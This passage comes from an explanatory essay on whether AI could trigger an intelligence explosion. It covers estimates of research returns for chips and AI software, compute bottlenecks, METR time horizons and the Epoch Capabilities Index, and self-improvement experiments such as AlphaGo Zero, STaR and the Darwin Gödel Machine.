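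Chips are also unusual. Bloom and colleagues report β for several other fields, and the last column of this table converts these values to r, again with λ = 1.

| Field | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Sales of individual firms | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| US economy | 5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Soybean yields | 4.4 to 7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
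| Corn yields | 6.2 to 9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

Research productivity here means the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Chips have the mildest diminishing returns in the table, but their research productivity fell faster than the US economy's because chip research expanded so quickly that it used up its easier ideas sooner. A steep fall in research productivity is therefore poor evidence against an explosion unless we also know how much progress the extra research produced. However, most of these fields have an r well below 1, so a self-improving AI whose research resembled crop breeding would slow down.

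The chip estimate also depends on which firms count. A narrower measure of relevant research gives an 8-fold rise in effort and an r of about 7, while a broader one gives a 26-fold rise and an r of about 4.6. Counting only Intel gives a 347-fold rise and an r of about 2.6, because Intel did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971 and then grew enormously. All these values are above 1, so the conclusion for chips holds under all three measures. In AI, where the estimates are closer to 1, the choice of firms could determine whether r is above 1.

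### Returns to research on AI software

AI software is the more relevant field because the AI researchers in the equation would run on it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has fallen.

| Task | Time for efficiency to double |
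|---|---|
| Training image-recognition systems, 2012 to 2019 | 16 months |
| Running image-recognition systems, 2012 to 2017 | 15 months |
| Training language models, 2012 to 2023 | about 8 months (95% range 5 to 14) |
| Running language models, per dollar, since late 2021 | about 3.6 months |
| Training systems to play Go | 4 months |
| Training systems to play the video game Dota | 25 days |

The figures for games cover short periods, and the cost of running a language model also falls when hardware gets cheaper or sellers cut their profit margins. Forethought settles on an estimate that efficiency doubles about every six months for language models. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so training efficiency doubled about every nine months.

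Training compute grew even faster, rising four- to fivefold a year for frontier models according to a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI. Combined with a doubling of efficiency every nine months, this multiplies effective compute by between 10 and 13 each year. Training compute accounts for more than half of that growth, measured in doublings, and a laboratory that stopped adding computing power would immediately lose that share.

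Estimating r requires comparing these growth rates with the growth of research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) did this for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production*. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives only a rough answer, so they also used statistical models in which progress has a trend, small random fluctuations and occasional jumps, such as the one in 2020 when the chess program Stockfish began to use neural networks. They combined these models with prior assumptions about the exponents, which helps when there are few data points. The table shows their results.

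| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) | 1.1 | 0.25 to 3.1 |

The central estimate for Stockfish was about 0.8. The other four central estimates were above 1, but only the interval for logic solvers was entirely above 1. The estimate for reinforcement learning concerns how much training data a system needs rather than how much computing power. On this evidence, r is more likely than not to be above 1 for AI software, but it could easily be below 1.

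Forethought also gives a rougher estimate of r for computer algorithms in general. For problems with large amounts of data, the median algorithm improved by 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4, which Forethought says should be treated very cautiously.

Forethought's best guess is that r for AI software is between 1 and 4. This is higher than the figures for computer vision because Forethought thinks that measurements of training efficiency leave out two kinds of progress. Developers improve models after training, for instance with better scaffolds, and they give models new abilities as well as achieving old ones with less compute. Forethought suggests that each might raise r by up to a factor of two. These multipliers are judgements rather than measurements, and they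 are valid only if the count of researchers already includes the people who made the extra progress. Otherwise, including their results but not their labour makes r too high.

Low and high values of r soon lead to very different rates of progress. Forethought imagines AI taking over all the research when software is doubling in a month. With an r of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in under a year, counting the first month, before progress slows further. With an r of 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r never changed, the whole infinite series of doublings would then finish in less than three months.

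But r has to fall to zero eventually, because software can improve only until it makes the best possible use of a fixed stock of chips. Forethought sees no reason to expect this limit to be just above human level, partly because it expects training the first AI able to automate AI research to take far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood. That suggests a lot of room for improvement, although it doesn't show how much effort the improvements would take.

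### Problems with the data and the model

The input data are particularly weak. Counts of researchers or papers in one field leave out ideas from other fields. For example, most language models use residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a network and became popular through work on computer vision. A count of language researchers leaves out the people who developed these connections, while a count of all AI researchers includes many who contributed nothing to language models. The narrower group often grows faster because it started smaller, so using it gives a lower r, as happened with Intel.

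Bloom and colleagues had the same problem outside computing. They wanted to include Nordhaus's long record of the falling price of light, but the improvements came from work in many areas, including electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. In a passage that Erdil and colleagues quote, they say they did not know how to construct a series for all the relevant research. A modern AI system also draws on many fields, including chip design and mathematics.

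The output is uncertain too, because researchers infer algorithmic efficiency from how much computing power different systems need for the same task. The result therefore depends on the task. The computing power needed to pass a narrow benchmark might fall sharply while the amount needed for a broader one hardly changes. An average growth rate would also obscure any speedup in language model progress after developers began training the models to reason.

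Erdil and colleagues report that measures of research effort often fail a more basic statistical test. At a minimum, they suggest, the equation should fit the data better with the measure than with λ set to zero, which would mean that research effort has no effect on progress. Research obviously matters, so these failures show how little information the data contain. When effort and efficiency both rise smoothly, it is hard to tell how much of the rise in efficiency effort caused, and the estimate of r depends heavily on assuming that effort caused all of the progress.

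The equation may also be wrong for automated research, the case that matters most. Jones wrote it for an economy in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but an automated laboratory might increase its research labour a million times over in a short period. A year of progress would then take 32 seconds by the equation if λ is 1, or about nine hours if λ is 0.5. Neither leaves time to train a model or run most experiments, and some discoveries have to wait for the results of others. The equation has no limit on how much research can happen at once because nobody came near such a limit in the data it was written for.

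It also treats a better AI as equivalent to more copies of the same AI. A more intelligent researcher might be worth far more than two ordinary ones, which would make the loop stronger. But if intelligence rises more slowly than efficiency, a measure based on intelligence would show less progress for the same effort. The estimates of r don't account for either possibility.

### Experiments need computing power

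AI research requires experiments as well as thinking, and experiments need chips. Laboratories' computing power grew rapidly during the years the data cover, but it stays fixed in the closed loop. Cunningham and colleagues list computing power for experiments among the possible bottlenecks, along with human labour, training data and the computing power to run and train models.

The equation can be extended to include E, the computing power available for experiments. Research effort is then L^(1−s) E^s, where L is labour and s is the weight of computing power. When AI supplies the labour and E is fixed, doubling efficiency doubles L but multiplies research effort by only 2^(1−s). Growth then accelerates only if (1−s) × r is above 1. If s is two thirds, for example, r has to exceed 3.

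The historical estimate of r changes as well. In a hypothetical laboratory, efficiency doubles 1.2 times a year, the number of researchers 0.6 times and computing power 1.8 times. If we count only researchers, r is 1.2/0.6, or 2, and an explosion looks likely. If computing power has a weight of two thirds and researchers one third, total effort doubles 1.4 times a year and r is only about 0.86. With computing power fixed, the loop then has a strength of one third of that, or about 0.3. The same records can therefore give a result above or below the threshold of 1, depending on whether computing power is counted.

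How far researchers can substitute for experiments therefore matters a great deal. The next table assumes that r is 2, λ is 1, β is 0.5, and the first doubling takes 12 months in every case.

| How research uses fixed computing power | Length of successive doublings, in months |
|---|---|
| It needs no experiments | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| Computing power has a weight of two thirds | 12, 13.5, 15.1, 17 |
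| Experiments set the pace and extra researchers add nothing | 12, 17, 24, 34 |

The table assumes that the compute needed for each experiment never falls, but Forethought argues that it would. If algorithmic progress made it possible to train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. In the extended equation, the number of experiments would then rise in proportion to A, as the number of AI researchers does. Doubling A would again double total research effort, and the condition would again be r above 1.

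This reply works if small experiments remain informative. If researchers have to test ideas on models close in size to the best ones, each experiment uses a fixed share of the laboratory's chips, and efficiency gains lead to better test models rather than more tests. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of its computing power, which is some evidence that small experiments are informative. But predicting how a known method will perform at larger scale is easier than finding out whether a new method works at that scale.

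AI researchers could also use their computing power better. Forethought suggests they might catch design errors before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear and study each result more thoroughly. They could also work more on scaffolds and prompts, which need relatively little computing power. Even so, Forethought lowers its estimate of r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 when computing power is fixed, and the lower range gives little support to either side.

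Better evidence would require laboratories to vary computing power deliberately. A company could randomly assign different amounts of it to similar research teams and compare how many useful improvements each team found. Past data can't separate the effect of computing power from the effect of the number of researchers because the two grew together.

### Gains that appear only at larger scale

Some algorithmic improvements save more computing power on larger problems. Suppose an old method needs n² steps to process n items and a new one needs n log₂ n. With a thousand items, the old method needs a million steps and the new one about 10,000, so the new method is about 100 times as efficient. With a million items, it is about 50,000 times as efficient. Someone who measured efficiency on the largest problem that each year's computers could handle would record an additional 500-fold gain as problems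 grew from a thousand items to a million, even if the new method had not changed.

Erdil and colleagues cite this dependence on scale as one reason a single number for software efficiency can mislead. It also directly affects the closed loop. If part of the recorded progress in AI came from old ideas that worked better as training runs got larger, that part resulted from larger budgets for chips and would disappear if computing power were fixed. The figure of 28% a year for algorithms in general has this weakness, because it applies to problems with large amounts of data.

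Growing computing power may also have made new ideas easier to find. Forethought points out that each new scale of hardware allowed researchers to look for methods that nobody had tried at that scale. If the scale were fixed, they would have to keep looking for new methods at that same scale, and β could be much higher than in the historical data.

The effect is limited because more efficient software lets a laboratory train a larger model on the same chips, so some gains from scale would continue without new hardware. Gains that depend on the total number of calculations would not. To separate the two in past progress, researchers would have to train models of several sizes with both old and new methods and compare them, because the best systems from different dates differ in both method and scale.

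### How short a round can get

Even with a strong feedback loop and plenty of computing power, each cycle takes time, because developers often train the most powerful models for months. Forethought replies that laboratories could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. If each run is shorter than the last, progress can keep accelerating.

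There must be some limit to how short a generation can get, and Ord proves that any minimum generation time rules out reaching infinity at a finite date. If the minimum were a day, at most 365 generations would fit into a year, and a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity.

An explosion in the ordinary sense is still possible. Under the equation dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time measured in months, A reaches infinity after one month if growth is continuous. If the gains instead arrive in monthly rounds, A rises to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and exceeds 10 trillion after six months. A never becomes infinite, but its growth rate rises every month.

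Ord also gives the example of a capability that grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. If the pattern continues, it rises about 310-fold in a year, compared with about threefold at a constant 10%. An observer who assumed that p was constant would conclude from the rising growth rate that the curve was a hyperbola and calculate a date when it would reach infinity, although this curve stays finite at every date.

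If the rounds can keep getting shorter, whether capability reaches infinity depends surprisingly little on the gain in each round. In one of Ord's examples, capability, A, starts at 1 and each round multiplies it by 2^A. The first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on. A reaches 2,048 within two years and an astronomical number shortly afterwards, but it never becomes infinite, because the total time taken by the rounds grows without limit. In a second example, the rounds get shorter very slightly faster and A gains only 1, then a half, then a third. A reaches infinity after about a hundred years, but passes 2,048 only in the last few seconds. Whether a process reaches infinity is therefore a poor guide to whether people would find it dangerous.

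Ord expects a minimum generation time to produce an explosion in several phases. Progress starts as an exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once generation time reaches its minimum, growth settles into a much faster exponential, provided each generation still improves the AI by the same proportion. Finally, progress levels off as the technology approaches its limits. An r above 1 is compatible with this path, but we can't infer from it how fast the third phase would be or how long it would last. Estimates of r also don't measure the minimum generation time, so Ord suggests that governments might require frontier laboratories to report their generation times.

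## What today's AI capability curves measure

Most claims of exponential AI progress now rely on one of two measures. One is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The other is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each measure gives a model a single number, and the familiar graphs plot those numbers against release dates.

### How METR computes a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It does not measure how long the model can work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks the results, notes that models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

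Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed humans on most of 170 tasks. The easiest take a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One of the harder ones, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours. Software engineers, machine learning engineers and security specialists made more than 800 timed attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or the researchers' estimate for the 21 tasks that had no successful attempts.

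Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted this curve to its results:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and zero into 50%, so the chance of success is 50% when t equals h. With natural logarithms and β equal to 1, the formula simplifies to h/(h + t). A model with a one-hour horizon then has an 80% chance of success at a 15-minute task, 50% at a one-hour task and 20% at a four-hour task. The 80% horizon in this example is four times shorter than the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter.

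Finally, METR fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for o3 (April 2025). On the fitted line, it doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. METR reports that an exponential fits the models up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend.

### A line through different models

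Each horizon describes one model, so growth appears only in comparisons between models, as in these estimates, which METR (2026) published in January with version 1.1 of the series.

| Model | Developer | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
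| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | 320 minutes |

Anthropic built Claude Opus 4.5 with its own staff and chips, not by improving OpenAI's GPT-5. Even the three OpenAI models form a lineage only to the extent that each helped build the next, which the graph does not record. Over the same years, developers kept adding training compute, and OpenAI's staff grew about 1.6-fold a year.

The line on METR's graph shows progress from one model to the next, not improvement in any single released model. Between the two versions of the series, GPT-4's estimated horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. These estimates changed mainly because METR changed the tasks; the models themselves had not got worse or better. A developer can improve a released model's performance with a better scaffold, but the graph still has only one point for that model.

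### Revisions and the 16-hour limit

The doubling time depends on which models and tasks go into it.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using the old estimates for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The shorter doubling times for recent models mean the percentage growth rate has risen. A self-improving system could produce that pattern, but so could a change in how laboratories spend their money. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about the new figures, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. For example, if reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 10% of a laboratory's compute while the total grows fourfold, the compute used for it grows 40-fold.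 That can't continue for long, because the share can't exceed 100%.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a statistical adjustment that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a METR note from that month, says the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The later figures in the table of models are therefore somewhat too high.

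The shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. Version 1.1 has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. When a model succeeds at almost every task, there are few failures to use in estimating the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

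Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than they affect the doubling time. If every task took people twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with uncertain human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. It remains untested whether METR's most skilled testers took the hardest tasks. If they did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the horizon would be growing faster than measured.

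METR extended the series in November 2026 with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

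These results matter because choosing what to study is part of research. Most of the older tasks have clear instructions and answers that can be checked automatically, and METR describes them as "cleaner" than real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research tasks than extrapolations of METR's curve predict, and that the gap is growing. AI systems could therefore be improving quickly at well-specified programming but much more slowly at other parts of AI research.

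### The same models on two scales

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in the ECI because any single benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. As in METR's statistical model, success depends on an AI's ability minus the difficulty of the test, but Epoch AI estimates both from benchmark scores, without timing any humans. The index's zero point and the size of a point are conventions, so differences between scores are meaningful but percentage growth rates are not.

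In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. In its later data, which run to September 2026, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The index therefore rises linearly over the same period in which METR's horizon rises exponentially.

The next table shows how much of this contrast comes from the unit. The ECI scores are Epoch AI's, and the horizons are METR's January figures, which omit o1 and GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026. The last column sets GPT-4 to 1 and doubles for every 4-point increase in ECI.

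| Model | Date | ECI | METR horizon | ECI converted to an exponential scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes | 1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | – | 17 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes | 66 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – | about 1,260 |

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the ECI rose by 24 points and the horizon rose 61-fold, or nearly six doublings. The last column therefore uses a rate of about 4 points per doubling. The step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra is about as large as the step from GPT-4 to o1 on the original scale, but about 75 times as large on the converted scale, although the test results are the same.

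The two measures roughly agree about the recent pace. At 4 ECI points per doubling of the horizon, a gain of 15 points a year means a doubling every 97 days, compared with METR's 89 days since 2024. This is a rough check because the conversion is based on only two models. But the measures should agree, because success in METR's formula depends on the logarithm of the horizon, and the ECI behaves much like that logarithm.

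Minutes of human work are easier to understand than index points, but multiplying a task's length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that it does. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and elsewhere it rose roughly in step with the logarithm of human time. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold gains.

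GPT-4 was near the start of that easy stretch and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was past its end, so some of the rapid growth after 2023 may come from the choice of unit. The unit cannot explain all of the growth, because the horizon also rose quickly between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which are both past the easy stretch. It doubled about 2.4 times in those nine months, or once every 113 days.

### Exponential computing power and linear gains

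The choice of unit also affects one of Thorstad's arguments against an intelligence explosion. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) compared performance records in five fields with the computing power behind each result. They found that linear improvements in performance required exponential increases in computing power.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power |
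|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points |
| Go | 246 Elo points |
| Weather, three days ahead | One third of a degree |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale |
| Oil exploration by BP | 43 percentage points in drilling success |

From 1957 to 2019, the computing power that chess programs used rose by about 38% a year, while their ratings rose by about 38 Elo points a year. Thorstad uses these records to argue that intelligence does not grow in proportion to hardware. If he is right, even exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow faster than exponentially. He invites defenders of the singularity hypothesis to supply a measure of performance that rises exponentially, and wrote in 2024 that no one had produced a plausible one.

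METR published its time horizon the following year, and it has the form of such a measure. A sceptic can reply that the logarithm of the time horizon rises in a straight line, but a defender can do the reverse with chess by converting Elo ratings, which are logarithmic, into odds. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 Elo points, which multiplies the odds by about four, counting a draw as half a win. This kind of conversion doesn't work in every case. A degree is a natural unit for a weather forecast, and BP's drilling success rate could not rise by 43 percentage points three times in a row, because it cannot exceed 100%.

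Thompson and colleagues also attribute between 49 and 94% of the variation in performance to computing power, including 88% in chess. These shares may be too high. Software improved during the same decades as hardware, so some of the gains attributed to computing power may have come from better methods. They cite a finding that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, several years before IBM's Deep Blue did so on a supercomputer.

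A better reply to Thorstad is that even if scores rise linearly, the same gain could be more useful at a higher starting score. An AI that needs help every few minutes saves a researcher little time, while one that can finish a week's project alone might replace much of the researcher's work.

Cunningham and colleagues use reports of how much AI helps engineers to make a rough estimate that each ECI point has raised productivity in AI research by about 9% since the launch of coding agents. At that rate, a gain of 15 points in a year would multiply productivity by about 3.6, so the score can rise linearly while AI's contribution to research grows exponentially.

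Acceleration sustains itself only if that contribution outpaces the rising difficulty of the research. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, this requires each point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They find that the actual gain per point is below this threshold but has been rising. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the graph of capability looks straight or curved. If Epoch AI made its points half as large, both percentages would shrink, but the gain would still be below the threshold.

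### Separating computing power from other causes

It is hard to tell from METR's trend alone how much of it comes from computing power, because computing power and methods improved together. To separate the two, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer trained its models in several sizes with essentially the same methods, so differences in time horizon within a family should mostly reflect computing power.

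For most of these models, Whitfill and colleagues estimated the horizon from benchmark scores instead of measuring it. On logarithmic scales, horizon and training compute lay close to a straight line, with a similar slope in both families. A 1% increase in compute lengthened the horizon by about 0.45%, so doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute. Frontier developers were multiplying their training compute by roughly that factor every year. This growth alone would have doubled the horizon about once a year, but the horizon was actually doubling about every seven months.

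Whitfill and colleagues attribute the rest to better algorithms, which they estimate multiplied effective compute by about 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. The evidence comes from only two model families, and the gains flattened somewhat among the largest models, though part of the flattening disappeared when the researchers adjusted for models that had too little training data for their size.

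Better algorithms have causes too, and Whitfill and colleagues assume that the limiting input is computing power for experiments. They use Jones's research equation with experimental compute in place of researchers. When compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency then grows in proportion to it, which gives:

growth rate of horizon = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is the 0.45 measured in the two families, and λ/β is the return to experimental compute. The equation implies that if compute grows half as fast, the horizon will also grow half as fast. Adding human researchers changes this only slightly. By the paper's rough estimate, halving the growth of compute while OpenAI's staff kept expanding would cut the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

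They applied the equation to OpenAI's own spending plans, as reported in September 2025, which imply slower growth in compute after about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would arrive seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays are longer still, rising from two years to seven for a one-week horizon.

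The model behind this forecast excludes an intelligence explosion by assumption, so the forecast is not evidence against one. Research labour, human or artificial, has no effect in the model's main equation, so better AI researchers cannot speed up progress. Whitfill and colleagues state this assumption and present the forecast as conditional on it. The straight lines in the two families do not test the assumption, because they show how horizons respond to compute when the algorithms stay the same.

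### Progress faster than inputs predict

A model like this is still useful for detecting a change in the sources of progress. Suppose a laboratory's compute and staff have grown at steady rates for years while the time horizon of its best model doubled every seven months. If the inputs keep growing at those rates but the horizon starts to double every three and a half months, the old relation between inputs and progress no longer explains the growth. A stronger feedback loop from AI to AI research would produce this kind of excess.

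But an excess can have other causes. METR's doubling time since 2024 is less than half the figure since 2019, although there is no evidence in the record that the growth rate of training compute doubled. Most of this change can't be due to AI systems doing research, because it began before coding agents were in wide use. The move to reinforcement learning is a more likely cause, and the revised tasks and Fithian's easy stretch may also contribute.

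To identify the cause, investigators would need a laboratory's records of training compute, experimental compute and staff, including how much went to each method. They would also need scores for its unreleased models. A public curve places each model at its release date, so it may not show an acceleration inside a company that holds back its best systems. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that this happened at Anthropic, where the public models alone could look like one jump followed by the old rate of progress.

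METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used such internal records. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that faster scaling of training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

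Even a clear excess would be evidence about a whole laboratory, with its staff, chips and many models working together. To test whether a single system can improve itself, researchers have to hold the staff and computing power fixed and let the system work on its own code or weights.

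## What happens when one system improves itself in experiments

Since at least 2017, researchers have run experiments in which a system changes part of itself, a benchmark scores the new version, and the system tries again. A task gain is a higher score on a task such as playing Go or fixing software bugs. A recursive gain is an increase in the system's ability to make further improvements. An intelligence explosion needs recursive gains, and task gains don't guarantee them. For example, a program could go from fixing 20% of bugs to fixing 50% and still be no better at improving itself.

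In 2015, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy similarly distinguished weak self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns, from strong self-improvement, which raises the ability to improve. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) conclude in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong form.

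### Self-play in board games

AlphaGo Zero could change only the weights of its neural network. It played Go against itself, using a search that looked ahead from each position. It then trained the network to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of each game. The search played better than the network alone, so the network always had a stronger player to imitate.

Within three days, AlphaGo Zero overtook the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind rated that program at 3,739 Elo points. AlphaGo Zero matched a later program, rated at 4,858, around day 21 and finished at 5,185 on day 40. Its gains therefore fell from about 62 points a day between days 3 and 21 to about 17 a day after that. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the percentage growth rate of playing strength fell too. AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, also learned chess. It overtook the leading chess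 program, Stockfish, after four hours of training and improved little in the remaining five.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) points out that the learning algorithms in this work were designed by humans and stayed fixed. A stronger player produced better games to learn from but never improved the algorithm itself. The plateau is therefore evidence about improvement under a fixed algorithm, and a system that could replace its algorithm might not stop at the same level.

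### Language models that train on their own answers

STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies a similar loop to language models. The model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers. The researchers keep the reasoning that leads to correct answers, train the original model on it, and repeat until the score stops rising. The model's weights change, while the problems, the answer key and the training method stay fixed. On a test of common-sense questions, a model with 6 billion parameters reached 72.5%, compared with 60% when it trained on the answers alone.

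*Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Weizhe Yuan and colleagues, tested self-improvement without an answer key. A model with 70 billion parameters wrote several answers to each question, graded them itself, and trained to prefer the ones it had graded highly. Training might also make the model a better grader, which would improve the next round. The table shows how often an automated judge preferred the model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, and how often the model's grades agreed with human rankings.

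| Stage | Preferred to GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The task gains were nearly steady, at 5.4 and then 5.1 points. The improvement in judging, which is closer to a recursive gain, was smaller and fell from 1.7 points to 1.3. Two rounds are too few to establish a trend. A follow-up paper from the same year, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, attributed the rapid saturation of such methods to judges that don't improve enough. Its experiment used a smaller model that was also trained to evaluate its own judgements, and the model's score on a related measure rose from 22.9% to 39.4% over four rounds. Making more of the loop trainable therefore seems to have let the model improve further before its gains levelled off.

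Self-correction without further training works less well. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite work in which models that criticise and revise their own answers stop improving after a few attempts, and often get worse without external feedback on which answers are right. They also describe model collapse, in which successive models, each trained on the previous one's output, gradually lose the variety of the original data. STaR is partly protected against this because it uses an answer key to discard reasoning that leads to wrong answers.

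### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after it proves that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible for most practical software. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proofs with tests.

The agent is a Python program built around the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It starts with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new agent on the benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. An agent can change its tools, prompts and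 workflow, but can't change the language model, the benchmark, or the rules for choosing parents.

Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source Python projects, rose from 20% to 50%. Progress was uneven, as two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. On the full set, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain nearly a third smaller.

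Some of the improvement carried over to another benchmark and another language model. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

The best evidence for a recursive gain comes from a control experiment in which the original agent made all the modifications. The agents it produced improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving and finished ahead. The main difference was that the full system let improved agents make modifications, so those agents were probably better at finding improvements as well as at fixing bugs. But Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether equal gains became easier to achieve from one agent to the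 next, so the result doesn't show acceleration.

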